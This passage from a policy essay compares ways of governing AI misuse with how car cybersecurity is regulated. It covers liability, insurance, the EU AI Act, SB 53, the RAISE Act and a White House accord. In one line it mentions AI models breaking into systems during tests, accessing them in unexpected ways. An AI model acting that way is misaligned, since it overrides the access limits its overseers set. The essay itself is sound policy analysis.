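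They also acknowledge the limits. Judges sometimes refuse to impose "enormous" liability because it seems unfair, so the worst disasters may produce the least compensation in proportion to the harm. Cases can take years or decades, and most settle before a court makes any new law. They expected plaintiffs to find a way to sue over misuse, and plaintiffs did, but more than a year and a half after the Florida shooting the parties were still arguing about whether the case could proceed. *Flynn*, the case about the hackable Jeeps, lasted seven years and never reached a verdict on whether Fiat Chrysler had been careless.

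Because people who misuse AI often cannot pay for the harm, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and expanded punitive damages to cover catastrophes too large to insure. Three of the seven people who wrote it work for the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or its research arm, so they would gain from compulsory insurance, but the proposals follow from the economic argument.

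Punitive damages could make a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens and bankrupts it. Suppose a criminal uses a model in an attack that does $5 million of damage, and the evidence shows that the same weak safeguards carried a one in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. A court would add $100 billion ÷ 1,000 = $100 million to the compensation. However, a jury would have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe with little evidence. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, which would limit this one to about $45 million.

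American courts could in principle impose strict liability without new legislation by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this possible but note that courts rarely add activities to this category, and usually stop applying the doctrine once a dangerous object has left its maker's control. The doctrine would therefore be a poor fit for open-weight models.

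### Insurers as regulators

Supporters of compulsory insurance hope it will reduce harm as well as guarantee payment, because an insurer that may have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. The insurer can charge careless customers more, inspect them, refuse cover to firms that skip basic precautions, and fund safety research. The danger is moral hazard, where people take less care once somebody else bears the loss. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

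Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that insurers probably won't make AI developers safer, based on the record of insurance against hacking. Cyber insurers have mostly not improved their customers' security, though they seemed ideally placed to do so. They have had little reliable data on which precautions work, so they have relied heavily on questionnaires that customers fill in themselves. An insurer that asks for more can lose the customer to a less demanding rival. Trout lists similar failures across the insurance industry, where critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win market share, and encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

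Cyber insurers have sometimes pushed customers to improve their security. When ransomware claims surged around 2020, they raised prices and began to require measures such as a second login step, but by then the losses had already occurred. Car insurers were equally slow to respond to Hyundais and Kias without immobilisers. Insurance works best for risks that produce a steady stream of claims, and the most serious forms of AI misuse have produced few or none.

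Trout accepts much of this criticism and asks when insurers do better. He argues that they have the most room to improve a firm's behaviour where the firm would behave worst without insurance. Their potential is therefore greatest for catastrophes that harm outsiders, which he thinks markets do too little to prevent, and overconfident founders make it greater still in frontier AI. Whether insurers realise this potential depends on who they are, how many compete, and what risk they cover. A risk is harder to manage when criminals change their methods, which is one reason cyber insurance is a discouraging example for AI misuse.

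For this reason he rejects a broad requirement that AI companies buy ordinary insurance, which he thinks would turn out as cyber insurance did. He would require only the few largest developers to insure, and only against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialised insurer that they own together. Such an insurer would have no rivals offering looser standards, and it would know every major developer's record. Developers would also have a reason to watch each other, because they would all pay for any one member's disaster. He would forbid them from using a captive, an insurer that belongs to the company it insures, because the company would still bear the risk itself.

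A jointly owned insurer could still favour its owners, for instance by setting standards that the largest developers already meet. It would also have less reason to prevent harm when lawsuits are unlikely to succeed. In the earlier example of the $30 million monitoring system, where the developer has a 20% chance of having to pay, an insurer that covered the full amount would save $10 million on average if its customer bought the system. That is five times what an uninsured developer with $2 billion would save, but only a third of the system's cost. Insurance means that payouts are no longer limited by the developer's assets, but it gives nobody a reason to prevent harm for which no court will make the developer pay.

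## Rules for AI set beside rules for cars

Rules can require a safeguard even where no court would make the developer pay for the harm. R155 does this for cars by requiring approval before sale. By December 2026, the European Union, two American states and the US government had all introduced rules or agreements that touch on AI misuse. None of them normally requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

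### Who checks, and what a failure costs

| | Who checks before release | Evidence required | Duties after release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R155 (cars) | An approval authority | Certified security management, full risk assessment, test results | Monitor for attacks, fix serious weaknesses, report every year | No sale without approval. EU fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |
| EU AI Act | The developer. The European Commission may also test | Model evaluations, including simulated attacks, and a risk assessment | Keep reducing risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Loss of market access |
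| California's SB 53 | The developer | Published safety plan and a report on each new model | Follow the plan, report critical incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | Published safety plan | Report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord | The developer and an auditor it hires | The company's own minimum standards for internal controls | Review by a board committee | None |
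| US testing framework | Government testers, if the developer agrees | Access to the model up to 30 days before release | Not public | None in the framework itself |

The EU's rules for AI come closest to those for cars. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, adds that the Commission can demand technical documents, order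 changes and take a model off the market, and that it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a developer to be fined solely for failing to hand over information properly. This power suits the problem well, since Toyota's concealment worked for as long as NHTSA did not know what to ask for. But the regulator still has to act first. An R155 authority must refuse approval if the evidence is incomplete, whereas an AI developer that hears nothing from Brussels can go ahead. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff.

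The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) fills in some of the detail of the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign the safety chapter must write a framework for managing severe risks, including the risk that a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and send the Commission a report on each model when they release it. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

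Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate explicit sexual content without the consent of the person shown. In January X blocked some of Grok's images only where they were illegal, so the ban could force X to extend the block. Pictures of people in bikinis, which made up much of the Grok scandal, may not be explicit enough to fall under the ban.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on publicity. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the law sets no minimum standard for the plan. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That definition excludes ordinary fraud and probably a shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge. New York's RAISE Act is similar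 but creates a state office to oversee companies and gives them less time to report incidents.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They must have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board review by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points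 out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord may do little about misuse even if every company keeps to it. The controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That describes a malfunction, like the break-ins during tests that summer, whereas in misuse the model does what its user expects. Auditors are supposed to monitor "model safety", so they could still examine filters and account monitoring, but the published commitments do not require it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

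Voluntary commitments can still have legal consequences. After the November midterm elections, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to think carefully before making such commitments and to check that they match what the company tells Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Breaking a public promise gives a state attorney general grounds for a case, and companies that fear this will promise less.

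The US testing framework comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026. The legal publication Lawfare explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the government may get access to top models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Outsiders do not know what the testers look for. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework, but the administration was still refusing to do so in early November.

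Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, and forced withdrawal is a harsher sanction for a developer than anything in the state laws. Unlike R155, the action came without published criteria, so other developers could not learn from it which safeguards would keep their own models on sale. Officials may also not always use such an open-ended power to favour safeguards. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes the White House as taking a regulatory approach to Anthropic, which had resisted pressure to remove protections from its technology.

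The EU's fines are a much stronger deterrent than California's. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion is deciding whether to buy the $30 million monitoring system from the earlier example. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so the system would be worth buying if leaving it out carried more than a 5% chance of that fine. In California, a developer certain to receive one $1 million fine would still save $29 million by leaving the system out. It might not be fined at all, because a company that never promised to monitor accounts does not break its own plan by failing to monitor them.

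### How far the car evidence carries over

A developer can change a model on its own servers overnight, while Fiat Chrysler needed about a year to update 80% of its hackable cars. Reputation and liability should therefore work better for hosted models than for cars, because the developer can fix a problem within days of being criticised, and a court would have little sympathy for a company that left an easy fix undone. But a developer can also loosen a filter overnight to please customers, and outsiders may never notice, whereas Hyundai could not take immobilisers out of cars it had already sold.

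Fast updates also make prior approval less useful. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked for the White House's science office, notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers update their models almost every week, so a model could change within weeks of being approved. R155's approval of each vehicle type therefore carries over badly to hosted models, but its certification of a company's processes carries over well.

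Reputation and liability put less pressure on developers of open-weight models than on carmakers. A scandal or a lawsuit can push a carmaker into a recall, however slow, but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The only pressure that matters is what the developer feels before release, when nothing has gone wrong yet and nobody is criticising it. This strengthens the case for checking open-weight models before release. A one-time check would also make most sense for these models, because the developer's own version doesn't change after people download it.

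Ball makes the opposite complaint, that liability would be too harsh on open models. He argues that a developer could always have protected a model better by keeping it closed, so courts would in effect hold open-weight developers liable however careful they were. This probably overstates the danger. The tugboat ruling depended on the missing precaution being cheap. For an open-weight developer, the equivalent precaution is not publishing, which would deprive the public of the research and competition that open models support. A court could weigh that loss and find the developer careful. American judgments are also hard to enforce against the Chinese firms that publish many of the strongest open models.

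The possible harm from AI misuse is larger too. Toyota paid its penalties and settlements and kept selling cars, and Hyundai and Kia will survive even if the insurers win. These cases are a fair guide to AI misuse that does moderate damage and happens often. They are a much weaker guide to an attack whose damage exceeds the developer's assets, because liability is weaker there than it was for any of the carmakers.

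Nuclear power is a better comparison for that kind of harm. Kierans and colleagues point out that the harm from a radioactive release could exceed any industry's ability to compensate, not just one firm's. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can buy. This gets victims some money quickly but doesn't make a disaster smaller. An industry-wide fund wouldn't solve the problem for AI either, unless whoever ran it could also require safeguards.

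Tests of AI models go out of date faster than tests of cars, which weakens rules as well as the pressures of reputation and liability. Thieves took about ten years to find an electronic way round immobilisers, while new jailbreaks appear all the time. Customers and investors can learn little about next year's attacks from a good safety test result, so it does little for a careful firm's reputation. Liability is weakened too, because a court might not rule on a 2025 filter until 2030, when nobody uses such filters.

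Legal definitions also go out of date. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI released its o1 models, which got better results by using more computing power on each answer. The small version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly not have been covered by the bill. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it misses fewer models, but over time it will cover many that are no longer near the frontier.

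There are also far fewer firms to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten US firms building the most capable systems. This should make reputational pressure stronger than in the car industry, since journalists, recruits and officials can follow every firm. It also helps regulators, since even the EU, with 36 evaluators, would have three or four for each of ten developers.

Having few firms helps victims much less, because a claim can fail when even a handful of firms are equally likely to be responsible. It also does not stop criminals from moving to the least protected model, as car thieves did when they sought out Hyundais and Kias.

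Carmakers had engineering standards for about a decade before R155 applied. ISO 26262, on the safety of electronics in cars, dates from 2011, and SAE's cybersecurity guidebook from 2016. Regulators could refer to an existing practice, and a court could have asked why a firm ignored it. Regulators and courts have much less to refer to for AI, which makes liability weaker for now. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) dates only from 2023, and companies can apply it as best suits their needs.

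Kierans and colleagues think even this framework could matter in court. A companion document from 2024 suggests that companies have a plan to halt a system whose risks are unacceptable, and they argue that a developer without such a plan is already breaching its duty of care. No court has ruled on this. A judge might treat a voluntary document's suggestion as one sensible idea among many. The argument would be stronger against a developer that had no plan when most others did.

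### Designs that combine rules with liability

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems that enforce security standards in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Their report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, was published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They found that the bodies that set up these systems did so because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The systems that worked had a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, more firms failed to comply.

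The White House accord does poorly by this test. It has a task force in charge, but the companies write their own standards, choose their own auditors and face no penalty. The EU's written rules include all four elements, but its weak point is likely to be the size of its staff.

RAND sets out four options for AI and rates them as follows. The ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, not measurements.

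| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards, with inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| Security standards for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

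The standards would mainly protect AI companies against intruders, including foreign governments. This would help limit misuse, because a thief who steals a model can run it without any filters. The standards would do less to stop a paying customer from misusing a model, so a regulator concerned with misuse would also need rules on filters and account monitoring.

Mitch and colleagues accept that strict binding standards could slow innovation, keep small firms out of the market and harm American competitiveness. A rule can avoid the harm to small firms by applying only to the few largest developers. Competition from abroad is harder to deal with. If American rules made every American model safe but Moonshot's next open model were equally capable, criminals would switch to it. The car industry had less of this problem, because a foreign carmaker cannot sell in Europe without European approval,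 while anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI companies rather than individual models. The rules would apply to any firm that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing, and would focus on how the firm works, including how it guards its secrets and watches for sabotage by its own staff. Legislators would not have to decide how to count a model's training, such as whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to create artificial training data. American law already regulates banks and insurers in much this way, because their risky products change quickly. R155 does the same for carmakers' security management.

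The weakness of this design is that a small company can release a dangerous model. If the White House's science adviser was right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on an Anthropic model's answers, a firm can acquire expensive abilities for less than the leaders spent. A spending threshold would miss a company that did this cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to be the only kind, so a regulator could keep a separate rule for any model that shows clearly dangerous abilities in testing. Companies can also follow good procedures and still make bad decisions. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found Japan's nuclear industry formally complied with rules before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while habitually overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge".

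Under Ball's own proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one and accept a yearly audit, and in return nobody could sue them for harm done by people who misused their models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its body withdrew its certificate. If the commission revoked a body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection at once, which should discourage firms from joining the most lenient body.

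Ball argues that lawsuits are a bad way to govern misuse of a technology on which everything else will run. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A federal scheme for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85% of its money to them, a far larger share than lawsuits do. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever is richest, which in a case about AI would often be the model's developer, even when another firm had carelessly built the product. But Ball acknowledges that many of the industries protected from lawsuits in this way are among the most heavily regulated in America. The comparison therefore supports replacing lawsuits with binding rules more than with oversight that a company may decline. Unlike a phone company, which does not listen to its customers' calls, a developer that hosts its model can screen every request.

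The earlier example shows when a developer would accept the trade. Without the monitoring system, the developer faced a 1% chance of a $10 billion attack. If the private body required the $30 million system, joining would make sense only if the developer expected to save at least $30 million in damages. With $2 billion in assets and a 20% chance of having to pay, it expects to pay only 1% × 20% × $2 billion = $4 million, so it would stay out. A developer that could pay for the whole attack would join once its chance of having to pay reached 30%. The trade therefore attracts firms that already have good reason to fear lawsuits and leaves out those that most need an added incentive.

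Certification might be worth more than the legal protection. Ball expects developers to rely heavily on their reputations when they sell to large companies, and a certificate would help customers tell a careful supplier from a careless one. But someone harmed because a certified developer was careless, though not grossly so, would get no compensation, and the proposal has no fund like the one for vaccine injuries. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to incidents below a threshold such as $500 million of property damage. Developers could then still be sued over the largest disasters, though the threat of a lawsuit is already weakest there because their assets are limited.

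Kierans and colleagues would keep liability and make it easier to apply. Developers would write down each unexpected ability they find in a model and the reasons for each safety decision, outside auditors would check the records, and an independent board could halt development. They draw on aviation, where software makers must document their work at every stage. They also point to nuclear law, under which an operator with inadequate security is liable for harm caused by third parties. The same rule for AI would settle much of the argument over whether a developer owes anything to the victims of its users.

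A developer that met the standard would get a cap on its liability, modelled on Price-Anderson. The cap is the weakest part of the proposal. In the monitoring example, a developer able to pay $10 billion, with a 20% chance of having to, saves $10 million in expected damages by installing the system. With a cap of $1 billion, it would save only $1 million. To make up the difference, the certification would have to require the system outright, and the developer would then install it because of the rule rather than the threat of liability.

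Written records can also be used as evidence against the firm that keeps them, which is why Toyota's managers cancelled the pedal change by word of mouth. Kierans and colleagues answer that good records protect a developer by proving that it took care. That is true of a careful developer, but a careless one is better off without records, so voluntary documentation would attract the firms that need it least. R155 avoids this problem because a carmaker must have the records to get its cars approved.
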